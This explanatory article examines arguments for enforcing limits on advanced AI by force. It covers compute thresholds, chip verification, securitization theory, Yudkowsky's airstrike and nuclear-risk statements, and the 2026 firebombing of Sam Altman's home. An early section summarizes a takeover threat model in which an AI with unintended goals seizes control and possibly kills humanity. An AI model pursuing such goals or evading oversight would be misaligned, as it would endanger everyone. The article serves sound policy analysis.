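# Military Force and National-Security Arguments in AI-Risk Advocacy, and How Critics Received Them

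## What limits on advanced AI are, and why enforcing them raises the question of force

Limits on advanced AI are laws or treaties that ban building AI systems above some level of power, or allow it only under supervision. The strictest proposals would stop work towards superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, everywhere and possibly for decades. Their supporters fear that ASI could wipe out humanity. Enforcing such a treaty means dealing with governments that refuse to sign, or that sign and cheat, and some of its advocates have said that states should be ready to use military force as a last resort. Other writers arrive at force, or the threat of it, because they see AI as a contest between great powers in which a state must deter its rivals or stay ahead of them. Public debate often treats these groups as if they wanted the same thing.

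### The extinction argument and the demand for a global limit

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, argue that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They point out that engineers do not write a modern AI system's behavior line by line. An automated training process sets the system's weights, which are hundreds of billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them why the system acted as it did or adjust them by hand to give it a chosen goal. Training nevertheless produces systems that pursue goals, and over increasingly long tasks. A system much more capable than people, with goals its makers never intended, could permanently take control from humanity. It might then cause extinction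 deliberately, for instance to keep humans from building a competing AI, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. Scher and colleagues also worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches humans across a wide range of tasks and would probably come before superintelligence, partly because it could take over AI research and speed up superintelligence's development.

Scher and colleagues offer these points as intuitions, without a full defense, and experts differ on the odds. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if someone builds AI that outperforms people at every task. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has estimated a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization, which is a broader category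 than extinction. These figures are all opinions, but the case for a halt does not depend on a high estimate. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint American and Chinese halt might gain a couple of years if nobody enforced it on the rest of the world. If the argument is right, the danger does not depend on who builds the system, because an uncontrolled superintelligence in one small country threatens people in all the others. Unlike most arms treaties, such as the landmine treaty, which does some good even though several large military powers have stayed out of it, a ban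 on ASI with one capable state outside it may only change who builds it first. The conclusion is therefore that a halt "must extend to all countries". This follows only for someone who thinks a single breach could be fatal; a reader who expects ASI to be dangerous but manageable could settle for a partial agreement. Scher and colleagues think a coalition led by the United States and China would attract nearly every other state, so the question of force concerns the states that stay out. They also concede that the political will for such a coalition does not yet exist.

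### Why chips and data centers are the point of control

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and computing power ("compute"). Data and algorithms are files that anyone can copy, but compute consists of physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why governments can regulate it. Authorities can detect it, because training a leading model often takes thousands of specialized chips in a large data center that uses a great deal of electricity. They can exclude people from it by withholding chips, and they can measure it. They can also monitor the supply, because a handful of companies dominate the key steps in designing and making the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that if governments can account for nearly all AI chips and confirm that these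 are doing something harmless, they can be confident that nobody is running a dangerous project in secret.

The usual legal instrument is a compute threshold, which limits AI training by the number of arithmetic operations it uses (counted in FLOP). Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper limit is strict enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. They would also forbid keeping more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth at 2025 prices) outside a monitored facility. In these debates, a large site run in defiance of such a ban is called a rogue data center.

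Limiting compute is an imperfect way to limit what AI can do. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a threshold that is safe when governments agree on it can become too high. Sastry and colleagues add that some narrow but dangerous models need little compute. To address these gaps, Scher and colleagues would also restrict certain kinds of AI research, which is much harder to police because inspectors have no site to visit.

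A data center is large and stays in one place, which makes it easy to inspect but also easy to attack. Compute governance does not in itself imply attacks. The enforcement methods that Sastry and colleagues explore are technical, such as physical limits on how many chips can work together, or a requirement that several parties approve a risky training run. But a data center is an obvious target for someone who has already decided that force may be necessary.

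### The range of enforcement tools

Within one country, a limit on AI can work like any other law. The government can fine a company that breaks it and send the police if the company ignores the fines. No police force has authority over states, so governments that want other states to respect a limit have to choose among measures that vary widely in severity.

Inspection is the mildest form of enforcement. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give inspectors two tasks, to check that the declared uses of AI chips comply with the rules and to look for undeclared chips. The methods include security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, interviews with staff, protection for whistleblowers, and ordinary espionage. They judge that the technical methods will probably remain open to evasion until engineers make substantial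 progress on them. A state may also turn the inspectors away. Others can then presume that it has something to hide, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, but this does not stop the state from using its chips.

Export controls deny a country the chips, or the chip-making machines, that a large AI project requires. According to Baker and colleagues, the United States already controls sales of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries, targeting military uses. Sanctions go further by penalizing a government or its officials in areas that may be unrelated to AI, for instance by cutting off trade or refusing visas.

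Except for espionage, the tools described so far either require the other side's consent or restrict what leaves a state's own territory and whom it does business with. Espionage is done without consent, but it only gathers information. The remaining tools disrupt, take or destroy what another country has. Cyber sabotage means breaking into computers to corrupt a training run or damage equipment, and the attacker can often deny having done it. Seizure means taking the chips, perhaps from a ship at sea or with soldiers on the ground. A kinetic strike is an attack with physical weapons, such as missiles or bombs. Security specialists use "counterproliferation" for active measures, from seizures to strikes, that stop others from acquiring a dangerous technology.

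The order of these tools by severity is only approximate. A long embargo can kill more people than a raid on an empty building, and a cyberattack that spread from a data center to the power grid could do more harm than either. Supporting one tool also doesn't commit anyone to supporting the next. Many people who favor export controls on chips would be appalled by an airstrike on a facility that uses them.

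### Four questions for telling proposals apart

"Using force to stop superintelligence" can describe acts that have little in common. They can differ in who uses the force, against whom, under what authority, and for what purpose. The most important difference in purpose is whether the force is meant to stop everyone from building superintelligence or only a rival.

Three invented cases illustrate the questions. In the first, sixty states have signed a treaty against ASI, and a state that has not joined begins a forbidden training run in a large data center. When sanctions fail, the coalition's aircraft destroy the site. In the second, there is no treaty, and a great power secretly sabotages a competitor's training run while its own companies continue theirs. In the third, a man who believes that an AI company will kill everyone sets fire to its offices.

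| Case | Who uses force | Against whom | Authority | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty coalition | Member states acting together | A state outside the treaty | The treaty, which the target never accepted | To stop everyone, members included |
| Great power | One state | A competing state | Its own decision | To stop a rival |
| Arsonist | A private person | A company | None | To stop this company, and perhaps everyone |

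A newspaper could describe both the coalition's airstrike and the great power's sabotage as an attack on a data center to prevent superintelligence. They differ because the coalition's members have given up the kind of AI development they are attacking, while the great power has not. The arsonist may share all of the coalition's beliefs about extinction, but he acts illegally and without a public decision behind him, and other companies continue their work afterward.

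Real cases will be harder to classify. A coalition led by the two leading AI powers might enforce a treaty sincerely and also enjoy keeping everyone else behind. There is also a serious legal question about whether the treaty gives the coalition any right against a state that never signed it. Still, the questions are enough to distinguish three proposals that readers easily confuse: AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME article, which wrote of airstrikes on data centers; the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues; and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance.

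### Securitization

Describing an issue as a matter of survival has political effects even if no one uses force. Scholars of international relations study these effects as securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. The idea comes from the Copenhagen School, a group around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute. The standard statement of it is the 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, by Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde.

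Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes securitization as starting when an actor, usually someone with authority, declares that a danger threatens the existence of something valued, the "referent object". This declaration is a "securitizing move", and it succeeds when the relevant audience accepts both the danger and the need for emergency measures. Traffic kills far more people each year than terrorism, yet governments treat road deaths as a matter for ordinary policy and have answered terrorism with mass surveillance and war. The theory concerns what people will permit once they see a danger as a threat to existence, and it does not deny that terrorists or advanced AI are dangerous.

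If an appeal to security succeeds, its audience will permit action outside the normal rules. Buzan and his co-authors wrote that such appeals had been "the key to legitimizing the use of force". Governments gain special powers, and opponents find it harder to argue. Other states may arm in response because they can't tell whether the new measures are defensive, leaving everyone less safe. This last effect is known as the security dilemma, a concept older than the theory.

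How states respond to AI depends a good deal on whose survival they think is at stake. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) analyzed twenty-five American texts from government, technical organizations and the press. Most of the technical and scientific texts presented AI as a danger to all of humanity, which scholars call macrosecuritization. Some government texts focused mainly on adversaries. The report of the National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress and the president, mentioned China 696 times, and about 11 percent of its coded passages concerned military matters, compared with less than 2 percent in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The sample is small, and a national security commission would be expected to write about the military. When AI is framed as a threat to the nation, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells expect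 states to militarize it, race, and take less care, and at the extreme to strike a competitor's data centers before the competitor gains an insurmountable lead. They call such a strike preemptive, but many lawyers would call it preventive, because they reserve "preemptive" for force used against an attack that is about to happen and use "preventive" when the danger is further off.

National security can also be an argument against having any limits on AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American officials and AI companies equate leadership in AI with national security, which turns regulation from a policy choice with several reasonable answers into a yes-or-no question of national survival. An advocate who uses security language to win support for a treaty may therefore strengthen the case for developing AI faster.

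Speaking for humanity avoids that problem but raises the question of who gets to decide what humanity is and how to protect it. Hobson and Corry (2023) ask this in *Existential security* and warn of "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". Their essay is about extinction risks in general, but the worry applies fairly strongly to a coalition in which two great powers decide which data centers may exist.

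Advocates could try to do without securitization. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think many AI rules don't need it. They compare a duty to report large training runs to what governments already require of drug makers and airlines. But they expect that a system in which governments register, monitor and control every AI above a certain capability would probably require securitization first. A worldwide halt would be more demanding than such a system.

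The theory describes these tendencies better than it predicts particular cases. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the research, finds that scholars have not agreed on how to tell when an audience has accepted that something is a threat, or on which audience counts. In 2003 Tony Blair failed to persuade the British public of the case for invading Iraq but still won the vote in Parliament. The opposite could happen with AI if voters came to believe that superintelligence is a mortal danger but the governments that command the aircraft did not.

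## What Yudkowsky proposed about airstrikes on data centers

The idea that AI-risk researchers want to bomb data centers comes mostly from a few sentences that Eliezer Yudkowsky published in March 2023. Yudkowsky helped found MIRI, the institute where Scher and colleagues later wrote their draft treaty. A TIME profile described him as a decision theorist who attended neither high school nor college, and as a founder of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their creators want. By then he had spent more than two decades warning that powerful AI would probably kill everyone.

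Yudkowsky's views on military enforcement appear in four places: a podcast interview from early 2023; a TIME article dated March 29, 2023, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*; clarifications he posted over the next two days; and a long essay from April 2026. What he said about nuclear weapons in the interview conflicts with the later texts, so it matters which one a critic quotes.

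### The TIME article

Yudkowsky was responding to an open letter that asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He thought a pause was better than none but did not sign, because he thought the letter understated the danger. He wrote that if anyone builds an AI much smarter than people under present conditions, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies. He also guessed that learning to build one safely could take thirty years or more. The proposal makes little sense without these two beliefs. Scher and colleagues would want a halt even if extinction were much less likely, but Yudkowsky expects it, and someone who expects extinction will accept costs that look monstrous to a reader who thinks the danger is remote.

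Yudkowsky called for a worldwide shutdown with no end date. Companies and governments would turn off all large clusters of GPUs (the chips used to train AI) and stop all large training runs. Governments would cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, and lower the cap over the years as training algorithms became more efficient. They would also track every GPU sold and immediately make international agreements to keep the forbidden work from moving abroad. Yudkowsky considered one exception, for AI trained only on problems in biology and never on text from the internet, but he was ready to drop it if it complicated anything.

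Yudkowsky wrote twice that governments and militaries would get no exemption. With such an exemption, the proposal would look much more like a bid for supremacy.

Soon after, Yudkowsky writes that if intelligence shows "a country outside the agreement" is building a GPU cluster, governments should be "less scared of a shooting conflict between nations" than of a breach of the moratorium. He says they should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

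Yudkowsky's proposal concerned a data center in a country that never joined the agreement. He did not discuss members that cheat, though he would presumably treat them at least as harshly. Building a cluster would be enough to trigger the strike, so it might come before the site had trained anything. He later called such a strike preemptive, but lawyers would usually call it preventive. The evidence would come from intelligence agencies, which have been badly wrong about forbidden weapons before, most famously in Iraq in 2003. He wanted diplomats to announce the policy in advance, but he did not include negotiation or sanctions between the discovery and the strike. The phrase "be willing" describes a readiness to act if the case arises. No data center met the description in 2023, because no such agreement existed.

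Yudkowsky then told governments to frame nothing as a conflict between national interests, and called anyone who talks of arms races a fool. If the policy started in the United States, China would have to see that the Americans were not seeking an advantage. This framing has a practical use, since China would be unlikely to sign a treaty it saw as a plan to contain it. In *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, VICE called the idea absurd and said that it ignored "hundreds of years of history and realpolitik". That dismissal is too hasty, because rival powers have sometimes cooperated against a shared danger, as the United States and the Soviet Union did against the spread of nuclear weapons. But a country whose data center was destroyed would still see a conflict of national interests, however the attackers described it.

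In the passage's last and most notorious sentence, Yudkowsky asked diplomats to make explicit that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". He also wanted them to make explicit that "allied nuclear countries are willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

The ranking is less extreme than it sounds, because anyone who believes that some people would survive a nuclear war but nobody would survive a hostile superintelligence will probably rank the two the same way. The commitment is harder to accept because it also depends on how likely each outcome is. A reader might think that a given training run has a one in a thousand chance of ending the world, and that bombing a nuclear power has a one in ten chance of starting a nuclear war. That reader could agree with Yudkowsky about which outcome is worse and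 still think the strike would be far too dangerous.

### What he said about nuclear weapons afterward

The article did not specify who would fire the nuclear weapons in such an exchange, and some readers concluded that Yudkowsky wanted to use them against countries that refused to sign. On March 31 he wrote that he had meant retaliation by the target. He said the allies should destroy the data center with conventional weapons even if its owner has nuclear weapons and threatens to use them. The taboo against using nuclear weapons first, he added, "continues to make sense to me".

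He thought any plain reading of the article would show this, though the article was a little less clear than that. The only attack in the passage is an airstrike on a data center, so a careful reader would probably understand what he meant. But he mentioned neither retaliation nor conventional weapons, so a hurried reader could misunderstand him even if no one had lied to them.

The clarification also leaves open the use of nuclear weapons in retaliation, since it rules out only first use. Yudkowsky wrote of "a coalition of nuclear countries", and presumably the coalition's own arsenal would help deter the target from retaliating. His position is therefore that nobody should start a nuclear war over a data center, but that the allies should accept some chance of having to fight one.

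He gave an example in which Britain, the United States and China come to believe that large training runs could kill everyone, and Russia starts building a large GPU farm. He argued that even if the three countries were certain Russia would answer an airstrike with nuclear weapons, they would not think it in their interest to let the work go on. The danger, in his view, is that Russia expects them to back down and they don't, so they should tell Russia well in advance what they believe and what they will do. He attributed the start of both world wars to a lack of this kind of clarity. He added that the three countries would need to be just as explicit if they were mistaken about the GPU farm, because Russia would still have to predict their behavior.

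This is a good argument for announcing such a policy once a coalition has adopted it, but it gives no reason to adopt the policy. The remark about mistaken allies shows why, since a coalition with a false belief about AI would be following the same advice if it bombed a harmless building. Whether the threat would work or start the war it is supposed to prevent is a separate question.

Yudkowsky did not expect any government to adopt the plan. He called it a horrible last resort, wrote that he had spent twenty years trying to create other options, and said he expected everyone to die.

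### The remark on the podcast

A few weeks before the article, Yudkowsky made a remark on Bankless, a podcast mostly about cryptocurrency, that fits badly with his clarification. The *Full Transcript* shows that a host asked why countries could not simply agree on restrictions, as they had managed to avoid destroying the world with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky replied that AI was a much harder case. He compared it to a bomb that people can make out of laundry detergent, which spits out gold until the pile reaches some unknown size and then ignites the atmosphere. He asked what "the winning world" would look like, and how anyone would get to a worldwide ban that covered even North Korea. Then he asked how the United States and China could ever sign a treaty under which "they would both use nuclear weapons against Russia" if Russia built too large a GPU cluster.

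He gave no answer, and the other host remarked that the topic seemed to be one of despair. Yudkowsky's remark was a rhetorical question about how far the world was from an adequate response, not a policy recommendation, and he did not develop it. Still, the treaty he described was part of his picture of a world that survives, so critics have some basis for reading the remark as approval of such a treaty. He said "use", though he might have meant only that the two powers would threaten Russia, or he might have been exaggerating to show how serious a real ban would have to be.

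Yudkowsky's statement of March 31 contradicts his podcast remark, since someone who supports the taboo on first use cannot also want two countries to answer the building of a data center with nuclear weapons. His defenders may want to call the statement a retraction, but he did not explicitly withdraw the remark or mention the podcast in either of his March 2023 clarifications or in his 2026 essay. The later, more careful position is still the better guide to his views, since he wrote it down, gave reasons for it and repeated it three years later.

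### The 2026 essay and the North Korean example

Yudkowsky restated the policy in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), which he wrote after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman. By then MIRI had drafted a treaty, which he summarized as a plan to collect the expensive chips that train and run large AIs in a limited number of data centers and allow their use only under international supervision.

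Yudkowsky's example this time was North Korea, which he says has about fifty nuclear bombs. In his scenario, North Korea steals chips and builds an unmonitored data center. He says diplomats should tell its government that the Americans and the Chinese are afraid for their lives and will bomb the site with conventional weapons unless North Korea closes it. If North Korea ignores the warning, he thinks the strike should go ahead. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, because it probably knows how badly that would end for it. But he would not let fear of nuclear retaliation stop the strike, because he thinks the data center would threaten an arrangement that protects everyone alive.

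The example fills a gap in the 2023 article by explicitly putting diplomacy before the strike. It is also easier to defend than the case he first described, because North Korea is a thief in it and most readers already distrust its government. In 2023 the target only had to be a country that was outside the agreement and building a cluster, perhaps with chips it had bought openly before anyone banned them.

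Yudkowsky hopes that his allies would seldom or never have to carry out such a threat, and he cites the control of nuclear weapons as evidence. For decades nuclear weapons spread much more slowly than pessimists had forecast, without the tyrannical world government that some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought was the only way to keep every country from getting the bomb. The comparison supports his claim that a ban doesn't require tyranny, but it is weaker support for the idea that a ban would hold everywhere, because North Korea has the fifty bombs in his own example. Nuclear controls can be a fair success even if a handful of countries get the bomb, but Yudkowsky believes that a single failure with superintelligence would kill everyone.

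### Why he named force openly

Critics asked Yudkowsky why he had mentioned airstrikes when he could have called for a treaty without saying how it would be enforced. On March 30, 2023, he gave a moral reason. He had learned from George Orwell and the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein that an honest political writer admits that politics rests on force. People who defy a law go to jail, he argued, and the police may shoot them if they try to escape. An effective treaty may likewise require sanctions that starve families, or a war. He wanted to state these consequences so that opponents could argue that they were too severe. He also insisted on the difference between lawful and unlawful force, which is important in the dispute over whether writing like his encourages private attacks.

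The 2026 essay adds practical reasons for mentioning enforcement. Many treaties exist mainly on paper, and he wanted nobody to mistake this one for one of those. He also expected the same critics to accuse him of naively forgetting enforcement if he left it out. Above all, a threat deters only if the other side understands it. He cites the view that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he read Britain's warnings himself, without diplomats to explain them, and mistook their polite language for softness. He thinks a similar misunderstanding may have led Saddam Hussein to invade Kuwait in 1990.

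The last argument is sound for governments addressing a rival. It applies less well to a magazine writer, who commands no military forces and whom no foreign government needs to understand. Honesty about the policy's consequences is a better justification for him. The drawback is that a vivid sentence about an airstrike spreads more widely than the conditions attached to it. Yudkowsky wrote in 2026 that TIME had given him only one day to write the article, and that he had thought he was wording the part about airstrikes quite carefully.

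### How the usual paraphrases compare with his words

| Paraphrase | Verdict | What Yudkowsky wrote or said |
|---|---|---|
| "Bomb data centers" | Incomplete | States should be willing to destroy, by airstrike, a data center that defies an international moratorium |
| "Nuke data centers" | False as an account of the article | The strike would be conventional, and he supports the taboo on nuclear first use |
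| "Threaten to nuke countries" that continue AI research | False as an account of the article | The allies would threaten a conventional strike and accept a risk of nuclear retaliation |
| "Nuclear war is preferable to advanced AI" | Fair as a ranking for someone who shares his forecast, incomplete as a policy | Preventing extinction by AI comes before preventing a full nuclear exchange |
| "Risk nuclear war to stop AI training" | Fair | Nuclear-armed allies should run "some risk" of an exchange to make large training runs less likely |

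Yudkowsky objects most strongly to the phrase "bombing data centers". He calls it a fabricated quotation and says that people who use it are lying. He is right that nobody should present it as a quotation from him, but it is not a lie as a paraphrase, since an airstrike on a building is a bombing in ordinary English. However, a reader who hears only "bomb data centers" may picture a man with a truck bomb, who would destroy one site while every other site kept running. Yudkowsky thinks such an attack would do no good even by the attacker's own standards. A fair short version, which many people would still find appalling, is that states should be willing to bomb data centers that defy an international ban.

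The claim about nuking is worse, because it changes the weapon and implies that Yudkowsky would break the taboo on nuclear weapons, which he defends. In his 2026 essay he says that a conventional missile would do quite well against a data center, so nothing else is needed. That may not be his whole view, since he also calls the taboo one of the great triumphs of the period after the Second World War. If a country built its data center deep inside a mountain, his view that extinction is worse than nuclear war would seem to conflict with the taboo, and he does not say which should take priority. The conflict might never arise in practice, because even a buried data center needs power and cooling from outside, and conventional weapons can reach those.

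VICE's article quotes Yudkowsky's sentences about airstrikes and nuclear risk in full, but it also falsely says that he wants the world to "threaten to nuke countries that won’t stop researching the new technology". The headline is closer to the truth, though it compares nuclear war with "developing advanced AI", while Yudkowsky compared it with human extinction. For him, developing advanced AI under present conditions is nearly the same as extinction, because he expects it to kill everyone. To a reader who doesn't expect that, the headline makes him sound willing to destroy the world to prevent a better chatbot. It also suggests that he regards nuclear war as an acceptable result of the policy, when he was arguing for a threat that he hoped would prevent both nuclear war and extinction.

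### The country that never signed

The critics' best objection, which none of these corrections answers, is that bombing a country outside the treaty goes beyond the ordinary enforcement that some of Yudkowsky's defenders describe. A treaty binds only the states that agree to it. Members can hold one another to their promises, but if they bomb a data center in a country that never joined, they are imposing a rule that country was free to refuse. Even among members, many treaties rely on diplomatic pressure, trade penalties or the threat that others will stop complying too, rather than on military force.

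On March 31, 2023, Yudkowsky conceded that most international agreements, including those on nuclear weapons, bind only their signatories, and that an alliance that announces its intention to strike a non-signatory is "extraordinary". But he defended the idea as necessary, writing that the plan could not work if every country had to join voluntarily.

Yudkowsky cited as a precedent Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq. He thinks that without the strike, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. The case shows that a state can destroy a dangerous facility abroad without starting a large war, but it is a poor model for what he proposed. Israel acted alone, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Israel was also outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Iraq had joined.

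In 2026 Yudkowsky relied more on a comparison with domestic law. He argued that people in a well-run country can predict when the state will use force and avoid it, for example by paying their taxes. A ban on superintelligence should work the same way, so that a government which builds no unmonitored data centers has nothing to fear. That predictability distinguishes enforcement of the ban from arbitrary violence, but a country outside the treaty still hasn't consented to it. Such a country has no vote on what the treaty's members decide, whereas the citizens of a democracy can vote out the people who made a bad law. Yudkowsky himself points out that a predictable rule can be unjust, and gives the example of a peasant who must hand over two thirds of the harvest.

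Yudkowsky's stronger reply does not depend on the treaty. If a product kills only customers who knowingly buy it, he leaves the matter to them and the company, and if it harms bystanders, cities or countries can set their own rules. But he argues that superintelligence would kill people on the other side of the planet, and that data centers in Iceland could produce the system that kills everyone even if such data centers were illegal everywhere else. On this view, the coalition is defending its own people, so it matters little whether Iceland has signed the treaty.

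That is probably the best case for the proposal, but it depends entirely on Yudkowsky's account of the danger. He mentions Iceland only to show that a ban has to be universal, and he does not suggest bombing it. Yet his reasoning applies to Iceland as much as to North Korea. It would apply to a peaceful democracy that never joined, bought its chips legally, and believes, as many AI researchers do, that the chance of extinction is low. A reader who would hesitate to bomb that country's data center either doubts the premise or wants more than the coalition's own judgment before anyone acts on it.

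### Who would use the force

Yudkowsky advocated the use of force by states. His proposal includes a threat against countries that don't sign the treaty, so his defenders mislead people when they reply that he only asked for a treaty. It is just as misleading to say that he wanted America to bomb its competitors, because his sentence about airstrikes presupposes an agreement among several countries, and the one about nuclear risk refers to allied nuclear powers. In his 2023 example, Britain, the United States and China act together against Russia; in his 2026 example, the United States and China act against North Korea. An American strike on a foreign data center while American companies kept training their own models would violate his rule against exceptions and be the kind of national contest he told governments to avoid.

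VICE named the United States and China as the countries most likely to bomb each other's data centers, and asked readers to imagine the response to a strike on San Antonio. In Yudkowsky's examples the two countries are partners, but his rule applies to any country outside the agreement. Chinese data centers would be targets if China stayed out, and those in San Antonio would be targets if China and others reached an agreement that the United States refused to join. An American reader who finds the policy reasonable when North Korea is the target may want to consider that case too.

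Two or three nuclear powers could fit the TIME article's description of a coalition, but they would not represent the consent of the world. Yudkowsky did not specify there how many countries would have to join before they could act against the rest, who would check the intelligence, or whether the accused government would get a hearing. Scher and colleagues had to face such questions when they tried to draft a treaty based on the idea.

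## Whether calling for state force encourages private violence

Yudkowsky wrote about what governments should do, but some critics think some of his readers may turn to violence themselves. They took the firebombing of Sam Altman's home in April 2026 as confirmation. The strength of that evidence depends partly on the motive of the man police arrested, which his lawyers and the prosecutors disagree about.

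### The attacks of April 2026

The most detailed official account is FBI agent Villalobos's sworn statement in *Criminal Complaint* (2026). Villalobos states that Daniel Moreno-Gama traveled from Texas to San Francisco and, at about 3:37 a.m. on April 10, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighboring houses that Altman owns. The device set fire to the top of a driveway gate and hurt nobody. At about 5:00 a.m. he reached OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair, and told security staff that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter, and an anti-AI document he had apparently written.

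Later that weekend there was a shooting near Altman's property. Feiner's *The attacks on Sam Altman are a warning for the AI world* treated it as an apparent second attack on Altman, but Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it was unrelated.

Commentators often pair the firebomb with a shooting in Indianapolis a few days earlier. On April 6, police found bullet holes in the home of Ron Gibson, a city-county councilor, and a note that read "No Data Centers". Gibson, whose child was in the house at the time, said someone had fired thirteen rounds at his front door. Good Morning America (2026) reported that he had supported a data center in his district that a city commission approved on April 1. CBS News reported that police called the shooting isolated and targeted but had not identified a suspect. A neighborhood group that opposed the data center condemned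 the violence, according to Mirror Indy (2026).

No public information about the Indianapolis case connects it with fear of superintelligence. People who live near proposed data centers mostly object to higher power bills and noise, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). The shooting may show that anger about AI is turning violent in several places at once, but it provides little evidence about the effect of warnings about extinction. That argument rests mostly on the San Francisco case.

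### The suspect's motives and contacts

Moreno-Gama's document has three parts, and Villalobos quotes from each. In the first, titled "Your Last Warning", he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed the names and addresses of people who appeared to be AI executives, board members and investors. He explained that if he was going to "advocate for others to kill and commit crimes", he had to lead by example. The second part is about "our impending extinction". The third is a letter urging Altman, if he survived, to redeem himself.

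Fear of extinction therefore seems to have been at least part of the motive. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026), an opinion piece, traces his beliefs to AI critics such as Yudkowsky, though it also quotes him telling a podcast that people must exhaust peaceful means before considering violence. In an online exchange with the hosts of a podcast about AI, he also discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", as Duffy reported in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*. The phrase refers to another model for him, Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, a crime unrelated to AI.

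Two activist groups had some contact with him. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, runs a public chat server that he joined about two years before the attack. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) reports that he posted 34 messages, none with an explicit call to violence, and that moderators warned him about an ambiguous one. He held no role in the group and attended no events. Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) quotes one of his posts, from December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act". Stop AI, which uses civil disobedience, says that he asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when he was told it would.

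These are the groups' own accounts, and both groups have an interest in distancing themselves from him. But nobody has produced evidence that either one encouraged him, and their moderators seem to have done roughly what a critic would want.

He faces both state and federal charges. The federal charges are attempted destruction of property, which carries up to 20 years, and possession of an unregistered weapon, which carries up to 10, according to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. The state charges include two counts of attempted murder, and Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026) puts the possible penalties at 19 years to life. He pleaded not guilty in state court on May 5. His public defender says he was in acute psychosis at the time. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said in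 the spring that she saw no evidence of mental illness and described a man who understood his mission and carried it out. At a hearing on July 8, the court heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion (treatment instead of prosecution), but the defense was not seeking it for now. The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

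The dispute over his mental state matters to the wider argument as well as to the verdict. If he was psychotic, his case is weaker evidence of what an ordinary reader might conclude from writing about extinction. But psychosis would not fully clear the writers of responsibility, since any large audience includes some people who are mentally ill.

### The incitement argument

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote two days after the attack that "doomers" should take "a serious look at what they have helped incite". He called the firebombing the logical outcome of the claim that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, which is roughly the title of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticized the movement, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalize young and anxious followers even without any call to violence.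 Spelled out, and with the proposals for military enforcement added, the argument runs as follows:

Premise 1: Advocates tell the public that AI will kill everyone unless someone stops it.

Premise 2: They also endorse force to stop it, in the hands of states.

Premise 3: A listener who accepts both may conclude that private force is justified too, especially if states do nothing.

Premise 4: People share responsibility for violence that their words make foreseeably more likely.

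Conclusion: The advocates share responsibility for attacks such as the one on Altman's home.

The first two premises are true of Yudkowsky, whose TIME article contains both, but not of everyone covered by Krishnan's word "doomers". Many people who worry about extinction have never endorsed an airstrike. In their remarks, Krishnan and Weiss-Blatt blame the prediction of extinction and don't use the second premise. The evidence about the suspect fits their version better, because the passages Villalobos quotes concern extinction and the guilt of AI executives and don't mention treaties, data centers abroad or military enforcement.

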